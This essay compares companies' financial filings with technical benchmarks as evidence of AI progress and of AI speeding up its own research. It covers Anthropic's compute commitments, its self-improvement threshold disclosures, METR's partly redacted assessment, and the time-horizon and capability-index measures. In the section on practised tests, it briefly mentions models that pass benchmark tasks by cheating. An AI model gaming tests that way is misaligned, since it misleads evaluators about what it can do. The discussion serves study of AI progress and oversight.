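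Competition is a more serious problem for Patel's argument. Suppose that an AI could do everything a $100,000 employee does and cost $2,000 a year to run. Rival developers would push its price down towards $2,000 and would earn about 2% of the wages they replaced. Their revenue would then be low even though the AI was very capable. For now, though, compute is scarce enough that Anthropic pays a large premium to get it quickly. Companies that could replace $100,000 employees with AI would bid against each other for the limited supply, which would keep the price high. Patel's inference is therefore reasonable today, but would be much weaker if compute were plentiful.

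Patel also predicted, according to Winsome Marketing's summary of his essay, that by 2030 AI models would earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year without automating all knowledge work. Even if revenue reached that level years early, he could still be right about automation. In August 2026, his *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Patel, 2026) discussed what will change once models can accumulate experience from their work as people do. He still placed that ability in the future, so eight months of record growth had apparently not persuaded him that models already had it.

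### Turning revenue into a date for automated coding

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses revenue to predict a specific ability. Its milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading developer would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. To link this to revenue, the group uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. With the best models at 161 in the group's mid-2026 update, that gives:

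future revenue = current revenue × 10^((future ECI − 161) ÷ 15)

The forecaster guesses how much the leading developer will be earning when it first has an Automated Coder, then works backwards to the score. Suppose the guess is $1 trillion a year and the leader now earns $65 billion:

points needed = 15 × log₁₀(1,000 ÷ 65) ≈ 18

The index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so this would take 1.2 years. If the guess were $10 trillion, it would take 2.2 years.

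Linking revenue to ability instead of to the calendar lets the forecast adjust when the pace of AI progress changes. In the model, the index depends on effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for software improvements. If companies build data centres more slowly, the index rises more slowly and the forecast revenue comes later. If AI speeds up coding, researchers can run experiments faster and improve the software sooner, so the forecast revenue comes earlier.

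The link between the index and revenue is poorly tested. The index rose by about 15 points a year while Anthropic's revenue rose about tenfold a year, so "tenfold per 15 points" may only reflect two steady trends that happened at the same time. Anything else that grew tenfold a year would have fitted the formula equally well. The group also acknowledges that the formula ignores other causes of revenue growth, such as a developer using more of its compute to serve customers, and that the true relationship might not be exponential.

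Part of Anthropic's tenfold growth came from taking customers from OpenAI. *Private Company Research Note*, an anonymous compilation of press figures, puts Anthropic's run-rate at $87 million in January 2024. OpenAI was then earning about $2 billion a year. The revenue of whichever company was in the lead has since grown about 3.8-fold a year, to $65 billion. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion in two years, compared with 1.2 years at Anthropic's tenfold rate.

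The group allowed for a slowdown by assuming that revenue is growing five- to sevenfold a year. From the end of July to the end of October, Anthropic's run-rate grew at a yearly rate of only about 2.3-fold. If that pace continues while the models keep improving as before, the formula will have been wrong about the link between revenue growth and model improvement.

The group itself gives more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. A simple version of this method assumes that the uplift above 1 doubles at regular intervals:

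uplift = 1 + (current uplift − 1) × 2^(months ÷ doubling time)

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates that the current uplift is 2, that the doubling time is five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. These estimates give an answer of about 21 months. They are uncertain too, since they rely partly on surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed.

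Three forecasting methods, based on revenue, coding uplift and the length of coding tasks AI can complete, gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident in the forecast. However, the same forecasters chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked values that fitted what they already believed. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had made the guesses behind each method.

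## What do filings reveal about progress that customers have not yet seen?

Coding uplift depends on the models that AI developers use themselves, some of which are better than any that customers can buy. A model may be writing code and running experiments for its successor long before it earns any revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a steady pace of improvement with one jump, when Mythos appeared. Adding the latest internal models raises the estimated pace since October 2025 from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier pace.

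Two parts of a prospectus might reveal progress that customers have not yet seen, though a company's revenue can't. One is the list of contracts for future compute, signed by managers who have seen the unreleased models. The other is the text, in which the company has to warn investors about its research and its risks.

### How much compute Anthropic has ordered

Reports of Anthropic's compute commitments vary enormously, even for the same filing:

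| Published | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | just over $180 billion | deals the company had announced |
| Leaked draft | $518 billion | compute contracts in the draft prospectus |
| 26 October | over $530 billion | compute services and leases over 8 to 10 years |
| 26 October | $630 billion | seven contracts |
| 26 October | ≈ $800 billion | readers' totals for the filing |
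| 2 November | $895.4 billion | all purchase commitments and leases, including some signed after September |
| 10 November | $900.9 billion | the same, updated |

AllMind counted the announced deals, and Almazora reported the figure in the draft. Anthropic left the total blank in its October filing, as Rijo points out, so readers calculated the three October figures themselves. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) gives the lowest figure, and Tully gives the middle one. Mowshowitz and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, both calculated the highest, about $800 billion.

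New business explains part of the increase. Between the draft and the October version, the maximum value of the SpaceX contract rose by $36 billion and the Google commitment by $3.4 billion. Together these could explain about a third of the gap between $518 billion and $630 billion. The rest may come from other new contracts or from a change in what was counted. The November total is larger still because it covers everything, including deals signed in October. Much of the apparent fivefold growth in Anthropic's commitments over two months was existing contracts becoming public, so reading the table as a time series would overstate the growth.

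AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion belongs to contracts that can already be terminated or that will start only if certain conditions are met, such as a supplier finding the money to build. That leaves about $682 billion firmly committed. Tully classed $441 billion of the seven October contracts as non-cancellable.

A contract's headline total can far exceed the amount at risk. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is counted at up to $120.5 billion, but after a short fixed term it can be ended with 90 days' notice. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic is then bound to pay only about $9 billion at any time.

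Dollar totals are also a poor guide to how many machines a developer has ordered. According to Particle.news' *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX $1.25 Billion Monthly for Colossus Compute*, the original $1.25 billion a month paid for about 220,000 chips, or roughly $7.80 per chip-hour. That is more than twice the highest price in Epoch AI's estimates of training costs. Either Anthropic was paying a large premium or the contract covered more machines than the 220,000 reported.

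### When the money falls due

The schedule is more informative than the total. The 2 November amendment put $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026. Eight days later the figure was $70.7 billion, with $451.6 billion expected by the end of 2030 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The first row of the next table is Anthropic's actual compute expense, calculated from its accounts, and the others are commitments:

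| Period | Total, $ billion | Average per year, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 to September 2026 | ≈ 22 | ≈ 22 |
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70.7 | 71 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 380.9 | 117 |
| 2031 to 2045 | ≈ 449 | 30 |

Anthropic has therefore ordered enough to raise its compute bill about 3.2-fold in a year. The comparison is rough, because some of the $70.7 billion may pay for equipment that the company will use for several years. Even so, the increase is close to the fourfold yearly growth that You measured for the past, and Anthropic will probably buy more at short notice. The schedule shows no sign of a sudden change of pace. Commitments drop after 2030 because Anthropic has not yet signed most of its contracts for those years, so the drop does not mean that managers expect to need less compute then. The commitments that remain are mostly the later years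 of very long agreements, such as TeraWulf's 20-year lease.

The schedule also roughly indicates how much revenue Anthropic needs. In the third quarter the company took in $1.72 for every dollar of compute expense. To keep that ratio, it would need about $122 billion of revenue in the year to September 2027, and about $200 billion a year on average from then until the end of 2030. Its revenue run-rate in October was already about $80 billion. Planning for $200 billion shows confidence, but Anthropic could reach that amount through wider adoption alone, without models that transform the economy.

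### Do the commitments reveal what executives believe?

An executive who doesn't believe that much better models are coming can still tell a reporter that they are, but would risk far more money by signing a contract that requires payment even if the machines sit unused. On that reasoning, Anthropic's several hundred billion dollars of firm commitments should be good evidence of what its managers expect.

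But the amount a company orders also depends on what it stands to lose by being wrong. At a conference in December 2025, EconoTimes reports, Dario Amodei explained that Anthropic has to arrange capacity years before it knows what revenue that capacity will bring. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors. If it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. Economists have a standard formula for this problem, in which a company should keep ordering until:

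chance that demand is below the order = profit lost per missing unit ÷ (profit lost per missing unit + cost per unused unit)

Suppose Larch AI, the invented developer, pays $1 for a unit of compute and earns $2 when customers use it. Larch misses out on $1 of profit for each unit it is short and loses $1 on each unit that goes unused, so it should order enough that demand is equally likely to be above or below its order. If it earns $4 per unit instead, it misses out on $3 for each unit it is short, and it should accept a 75% chance of having ordered too much.

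Suppose Larch's managers see a 10% chance they will need less than $300 million of compute, a 50% chance they will need less than $600 million, and a 75% chance they will need less than $1 billion. They could order any of these amounts, depending on profits and how much risk they can bear, so their order could more than triple without any change in what they expect of AI.

Amodei said that Anthropic planned around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, so its managers thought there was about a 90% chance that demand would be higher. Under the formula, that choice makes sense only if an unused unit is nine times as bad as a missing one, which is plausible for a company that might go bankrupt. If Anthropic still plans this way, its managers see $200 billion in annual revenue as quite a cautious assumption for the end of the decade, and the commitments greatly understate what they think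 is likely.

There are reasons to doubt that it still does. That December, Amodei also said in an interview recalled by Fortune (2026), "I'd rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center". Since then Anthropic has paid a large premium for short-term compute, which showed how expensive a shortage can be. It has also become much richer. Its stock market listing alone raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News, more than all the commitments due in the first twelve months. Some suppliers also help to pay. Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon provides a credit facility that becomes available as it delivers compute. More cash makes bankruptcy less likely, and experience of a shortage makes caution less attractive. Both would lead Anthropic to order more compute even if its managers' view of the technology hadn't changed.

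Competition has a similar effect. When chips and electricity are scarce, capacity that Anthropic doesn't reserve may go to OpenAI or Google, and managers may sign contracts early mainly to avoid being shut out.

The commitments are good evidence that Anthropic's managers expect demand to keep growing. They are also some evidence against a hidden research failure, because managers who had just seen their next models disappoint would probably have signed fewer contracts that they couldn't cancel. They are much weaker evidence of a hidden acceleration in progress, since fear of a shortage and cheap capital could have led managers to place the same orders.

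### What Anthropic has told investors about AI that improves AI

Anthropic's prospectus directly discusses the company's plan to use AI to build better AI, which it calls "closing the loop", as Mowshowitz notes. Huxiu counted nine risk factors about safety, six of which concern the AI itself. These include recursive self-improvement, another name for the same plan. The passages contain little about how far the company has got.

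The amendments are more specific, because they refer to a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for when stronger AI requires stronger safeguards. The threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The company appears to set the threshold at a factor of 2.

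On 2 November, Anthropic added a warning that it "may imminently meet" this definition, based on internal estimates and expectations for future models. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) reports that the company had not found that any current model crossed the threshold and was still studying the data. The company also said it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight, even if that became technically possible.

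Eight days later, in its amendment of 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because the threshold covers both observed and expected acceleration.

Anthropic's research probably didn't change much in those eight days, but the company was about to become liable to buyers of its shares. An outside assessment of the same question had also appeared on 5 November. The timing of the announcement may therefore have more to do with disclosure than with any new result.

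The announcement is still more informative than most risk factors, because meeting this threshold brings extra safety obligations. But investors may well pay more for a company whose AI speeds up its own research, and Anthropic was about to sell them shares. The company gave investors no figure they could check for the speed-up.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, did publish figures. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams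 Building AI* (2026) points out that the evaluators saw scores for unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves.

They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and an answer that someone can check. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores had risen in the earlier period with how fast they had risen since:

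acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before

For example, if the earlier rate was 15 points a year, a ratio of 2 means it has risen to 30. METR's best estimate from the index was 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which means the models improved about as much in the last year as they would have in nearly two years at the old rate.

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because the ratio also depends on how the evaluators analysed the scores. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the ratio to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which could make its recent gains look larger than they were, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Overall, METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near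 1.3 or 3.

Anthropic's models now solve so many benchmark tasks that some tests can barely measure further improvement. METR also acknowledged that progress may have been unusually slow during its comparison period, which would exaggerate the acceleration, and that success on well-specified tasks may not carry over to messier work.

METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, so even exact figures for training spending in a company's accounts would not have revealed it.

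### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and emphasised that this was very uncertain. Other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. The guess allows a simple calculation. If progress is twice as fast as before, the extra speed is 1.0 times the old rate, and AI accounts for 0.8 of that:

speed-up due to AI = 1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8

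This may help explain why METR could report a doubling while Anthropic said that it had not based its announcement on current models. If the threshold counts only the part of the acceleration that AI causes, METR's central estimate falls just short of a factor of 2. That shortfall is far too small to show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, since an overall ratio of 3 would give 2.6 and a ratio of 1.3 would give 1.24. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the assessment as her colleagues' work, read the same evidence differently. Mowshowitz quotes her as writing that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

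The 1.8 does not mean that AI was doing the research alone. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic's staff have reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from the Mythos Preview model. That doesn't mean the models progress four times as fast, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to run, and people tend to misjudge how much a tool helps them. In May, METR (2026) had already found that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way the company framed the questions.

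### What investors and outside evaluators learn

Brinsa's account of the August risk report shows that METR, which read the private version, learned more than public readers did. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the company's data that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public statement that the factor was "not yet" 2 was defensible, but "roughly 2" would have given readers a much better idea of what Anthropic knew. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

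METR's evaluators also saw more than the public can read. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic, which could remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR could reveal that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, but readers can't check whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusion. METR described much of that evidence as open to several interpretations.

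Securities law and outside evaluation reveal different information. The law requires a company to tell investors what is likely to affect the value of their shares. That is why outsiders now have a payment schedule for Anthropic's compute, which METR did not publish. But investors don't necessarily need a measurement of research speed, and the company writes its own disclosures. An evaluator can ask a technical question, demand the relevant data and publish an answer that the company dislikes. However, METR depends on companies for access, and acknowledges that criticising their redactions could affect whether they grant it again. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

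Financial accounts and outside assessments could complement each other better than they do. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between improving capabilities and safety, which its accounts do not show, but Anthropic dropped this part midway. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full assessment and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic for it. Legislators could then judge the unpublished evidence without Anthropic having to reveal it to competitors.

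### What developers could disclose about internal models

Regular disclosure might be more useful than a subpoena. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers disclose what their internally used models can do, how staff use them, how the company guards against accidents, and who is in charge of the models. Their proposal also covers publicly available models if developers use them for sensitive internal work such as research or generating training data.

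Several of their items would provide direct evidence about the pace of progress:

- scores for internal models on a few benchmarks related to AI research, after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner
- the share of internal inference that runs on these models
- how long models typically work without human direction, from seconds to days
- the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews

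The benchmark scores would show improvements that customers can't yet see. A rising share of inference and longer unsupervised work would together suggest that AI was taking over more of the research. None of these figures would be enough by itself. For example, a company might stop reviewing changes because its models had become reliable, or because it was in a hurry.

Existing laws don't require this much detail. California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers are expected to describe how they have used a model, including to develop other models. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what information about internal use developers must provide.

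Developers have some good reasons for secrecy. Rivals could use data on how a company divides its compute to infer its research strategy or to detect a large training run months before the release. If one developer disclosed that it had moved a lot of computing to internal research, others might do the same, which could speed up the race. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries or delayed figures and giving the sensitive details only to regulators or trusted evaluators. For instance, a developer could publish the speed of its internal progress relative to a base year without revealing the methods behind it.

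If Anthropic reported scores for its best internal model every 90 days, alongside the quarterly accounts it now has to publish, outsiders could compare each quarter's research spending with the improvement that followed. They could also see how long an improvement takes to reach customers, and whether that delay is growing.

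## How do financial figures compare with technical benchmarks?

Comparing research spending with the improvement in AI that follows requires a measure of improvement from outside the financial accounts. Researchers who study the pace of AI progress rely mostly on the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a set success rate.

### How the two measures work

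METR gives models more than 200 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the length of most tasks comes from paying skilled professionals to do them and averaging the times of those who succeed. A model tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success to task length:

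odds of success = (time horizon ÷ task length)^k

The number k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose k is 1 and a model has a time horizon of two hours. Its odds of success are 1 to 1 on a two-hour task (50%), 1 to 4 on an eight-hour task (20%) and 4 to 1 on a half-hour task (80%). METR would report a 50% time horizon of two hours and an 80% time horizon of 30 minutes.

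The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. It is also an average over very uneven results. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time and had mixed results on the rest.

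METR's newest results came out on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon, which measures the length of tasks models can finish, doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year. In METR's first dataset, which covered 2019 to 2025, it doubled every 196 days, or grew 3.6-fold in a year.

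Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra currently lead the Epoch index, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). The best score in mid-2026 was 161.

Both measures use item-response theory, a statistical method from school testing that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test takers together. METR then converts ability into human working time. Epoch skips this step (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*), so its index can include benchmarks that nobody has timed people on, but a point on the index has no meaning outside it. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed assumes that a point near the top of the scale represents as much improvement as a point lower down, which can't be checked from the scores alone.

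### Ceilings and uncertain lengths

METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it used until the November update. The problem was already visible in March, when *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model failed so few tasks that METR could hardly tell where its success rate would fall to 50%.

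METR also knows least about the length of its long tasks. In January, METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. The November update adds much longer tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes their lengths as estimates too. The "working week" therefore depends partly on someone's judgement of how long a person would need.

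Errors in the task lengths affect the estimated pace of progress less than the level of the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. If all the lengths are wrong by the same factor, the doubling time does not change. The check could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time. METR's choice of statistical model modestly affects the level of the horizons. METR (2026) found in March that capping task lengths at eight hours lowered the 50% horizons by 10% to 15%.

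The same proportional increase in the horizon doesn't always represent the same improvement. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for the models. A model whose horizon rose from three minutes to 30 had therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rose from 30 minutes to five hours, though both horizons grew tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

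It is harder to tell whether the growth is speeding up. The researcher Thomas Kwa writes in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* that one assumption about this could move the AI Futures Project's date for an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined to answer the question.

### Practised tests and missing results

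Developers can train a model on tasks similar to those in a benchmark, which may raise the score much more than it improves the model. A popular target is SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix reported problems in Python software. Epoch AI writes that Anthropic often lists it first when announcing a model and that raising the score is part of some people's jobs. METR keeps some of its tasks private, which makes them harder to train for. It also looks for runs in which a model succeeded by cheating, and has several people review the suspicious ones.

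A developer can publish its model's good benchmark scores and omit the others, so the average published score may rise faster than ability does. METR has less reason to overstate a model's ability, but it can't test every model. In August 2026, its list had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, and METR warned readers not to treat the list as a complete record of the most capable models.

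### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks come with full instructions and a program that scores the result, whereas most jobs involve other people, past decisions that are only partly remembered, and results that no program can score. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. The people METR timed were also new to each task, so an eight-hour horizon is closer to a day's work by a new contractor than by an experienced employee.

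Even the highest-scoring models do poorly by ordinary workplace standards. Hong tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Still, newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. Judgement seems to be improving too, but nobody has a doubling time for it.

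Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap between benchmarks and real work using results that OpenAI and Google have published for their models on tasks from inside the companies. He calculated that benchmark-based horizons at 80% success were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models at the start of September, he put the benchmark-based horizon at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes.

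The exact ratios are doubtful because Naam converted Epoch index scores into time horizons instead of using METR's measurements, and because some internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But the direction of the gap agrees with Hong's test and METR's warnings. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, since a constant gap would not affect the measured pace of progress. The evidence is that OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. If that continues, benchmarks overstate how fast models are improving at real work, but four months of data from one company are too little to establish that the gap is growing.

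Revenue doesn't have this particular weakness, because customers use the models for their own messy work and stop paying if the results are bad.

### What forecasters expected of 2025

A survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, makes it possible to compare how well people predicted the two kinds of figure. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast several benchmark scores and the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for the end of the year. Epoch AI published the results:

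| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

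On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the code a model starts with, and a score of 1 matches a human expert. The outcome of 1.13 comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven problems. Epoch thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher, which would make the forecast less accurate than it looks.

Most of the respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They were not typical of the public or of economists, and were about as optimistic about AI as any group of forecasters is likely to be, but they still expected only about half the revenue the companies reached.

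Part of the error came from the survey itself, which showed respondents a starting point of $4.7 billion that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had annualised revenue of about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the outdated figure, and the same multiple of $6.4 billion is $21.8 billion. The old baseline could explain about $6 billion of a miss of more than $14 billion. Epoch's own correction is smaller. Many respondents who gave reasons expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

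Most of the remaining error arose because revenue grew about 4.8-fold, faster than nearly everyone expected. Confusion about the question probably explains little of it. Some people may have forecast the year's total revenue, which would be lower than the annualised figure, but only two of the 33 who explained their revenue forecasts clearly meant the total, while nine clearly meant the annualised figure.

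The benchmark forecasts look better partly because percentages have a ceiling. On Cybench, respondents expected models to fail 38% of the tasks, but the models failed 18%. The forecast failure rate was about twice the actual rate, an error about as large as the one on revenue. Benchmark forecasts can also be badly wrong in other years. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Her forecast looked too low by March.

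Still, the median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were nearly exact, while the same forecasters were far off on revenue. Predicting several scores accurately evidently wasn't enough to predict what customers would pay. Revenue therefore contained information that the scores lacked, although that information may have been about how quickly companies adopt AI rather than about the models.

### Do better scores bring in more revenue?

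The most direct evidence is the finding of Zhang and colleagues that an advantage of one unit on their benchmark-based scale, about a year's progress at the frontier, multiplies a version's share on OpenRouter by about 15. The estimate comes from 11,004 weekly observations of paid versions. It allows for price, speed and each developer's general popularity, so it doesn't merely reflect customers' preference for a famous name. The general formula is:

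share multiplier = e^(2.74 × capability advantage)

A half-unit increase multiplies the share by about 4. The estimate of 2.74 has a standard error of 0.37, so the 95% range for a one-unit increase is a multiplier of about 7 to 32. Even the lower end is a large effect, so benchmark scores clearly measure something these buyers want, or something correlated with it.

The formula describes how customers choose between models on sale in the same week, so it can't convert benchmark progress into revenue growth for the whole industry. If every model, including the free ones, improved by one unit at the same time, no model's share would change, but total spending might rise a great deal or hardly at all. The data also leave out large companies with negotiated contracts.

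Comparing only price and use can hide the effect of capability. *State of AI* (2026), another analysis of OpenRouter data, finds almost no relationship between a model's price and its use. A 10% lower price is associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Zhang and colleagues, who hold capability constant, find that the same price difference is associated with an increase in share of about 7.5%. Expensive models tend to be better, so when capability isn't held constant, the effects of quality and price on use roughly cancel out.

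Token counts are a poor substitute for financial figures or technical benchmarks. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) cites data from Vercel, a cloud platform for software developers. Between June and July 2026, the number of OpenAI tokens passing through the platform nearly doubled, but their value at published prices rose by only about 15%. The average token was therefore worth roughly 40% less, presumably because customers moved to cheaper models or cheaper kinds of token.

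### The two kinds of evidence side by side

| | Financial figures | Technical benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | weeks after a quarter ends, once a company is listed | days to months after a model's release |
| Unreleased models | affect costs and commitments, but not revenue | visible only if the developer allows it |
| Ease of manipulation | hard in audited accounts, easier in run-rates and adjusted profits | fairly easy through training on similar tasks |
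| Upper limit | none that matters yet | often close to 100% |
| Comparability over time | same unit every year, but prices and market shares change | good on one test until models solve it |
| Sense of progress | usefulness to customers, and cost if prices are known | what models can do |

Benchmark results usually arrive sooner than financial figures, since METR can test a model in one or two weeks if nothing goes wrong. But METR added no new models to its public chart between May and the November update, and in that time Anthropic published accounts for the first three quarters of the year. Even with earlier filing deadlines, revenue would lag behind a model's release because customers need time to adopt it.

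Neither financial figures nor technical benchmarks give outsiders a good view of unreleased models. Developers sometimes let evaluators test these models, but METR publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public. Anthropic showed METR scores for unreleased models but redacted most of the key evidence.

The strongest point in favour of revenue is that it has no upper limit. Once a model solves half the problems in FrontierMath, no later model can score three times as high, whereas a company's revenue can triple and then triple again. The Epoch index avoids this ceiling by adding harder benchmarks as models master the old ones, but the resulting scale is difficult to interpret. Dollars are easier to interpret, but revenue reflects both progress in AI and how widely it is adopted.

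### Updating on Anthropic's slower third quarter

An observer can use likelihood ratios to combine the two kinds of evidence. Suppose the observer wants to know whether the best models, from any company, improved more slowly in the summer of 2026 than in the preceding months, and starts with a 20% probability that they did, or odds of 0.25 to one. All the probabilities in this example are invented.

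Anthropic then reports that its quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%. The observer thinks such a fall had a 70% chance if progress had slowed and a 50% chance even if it had not, because growth often falls when competitors catch up or a market fills. The likelihood ratio is 70 divided by 50, or 1.4.

Next, METR reports that the time horizon is still doubling every 3.6 months. The observer thinks this report had a 16% chance of appearing if progress had slowed and an 80% chance if it had not, a likelihood ratio of 0.2.

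| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds that progress slowed | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 0.25 | 20% |
| Anthropic's slower growth | 1.4 | 0.35 | 26% |
| The time horizon keeps doubling | 0.2 | 0.07 | 7% |

The order of the evidence makes no difference. The technical evidence alone would have lowered the probability to about 5%, so the weak quarter changes the final probability by only two percentage points.

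The technical ratio depends on how much the observer trusts the benchmark. If developers train heavily on similar tasks, the measured horizon might keep doubling even if progress on real work had slowed. Raising the chance of continued doubling despite a slowdown from 16% to 48% changes the ratio from 0.2 to 0.6 and the final probability from 7% to 17%. Someone who finds Naam's argument convincing should use a ratio closer to 0.6.

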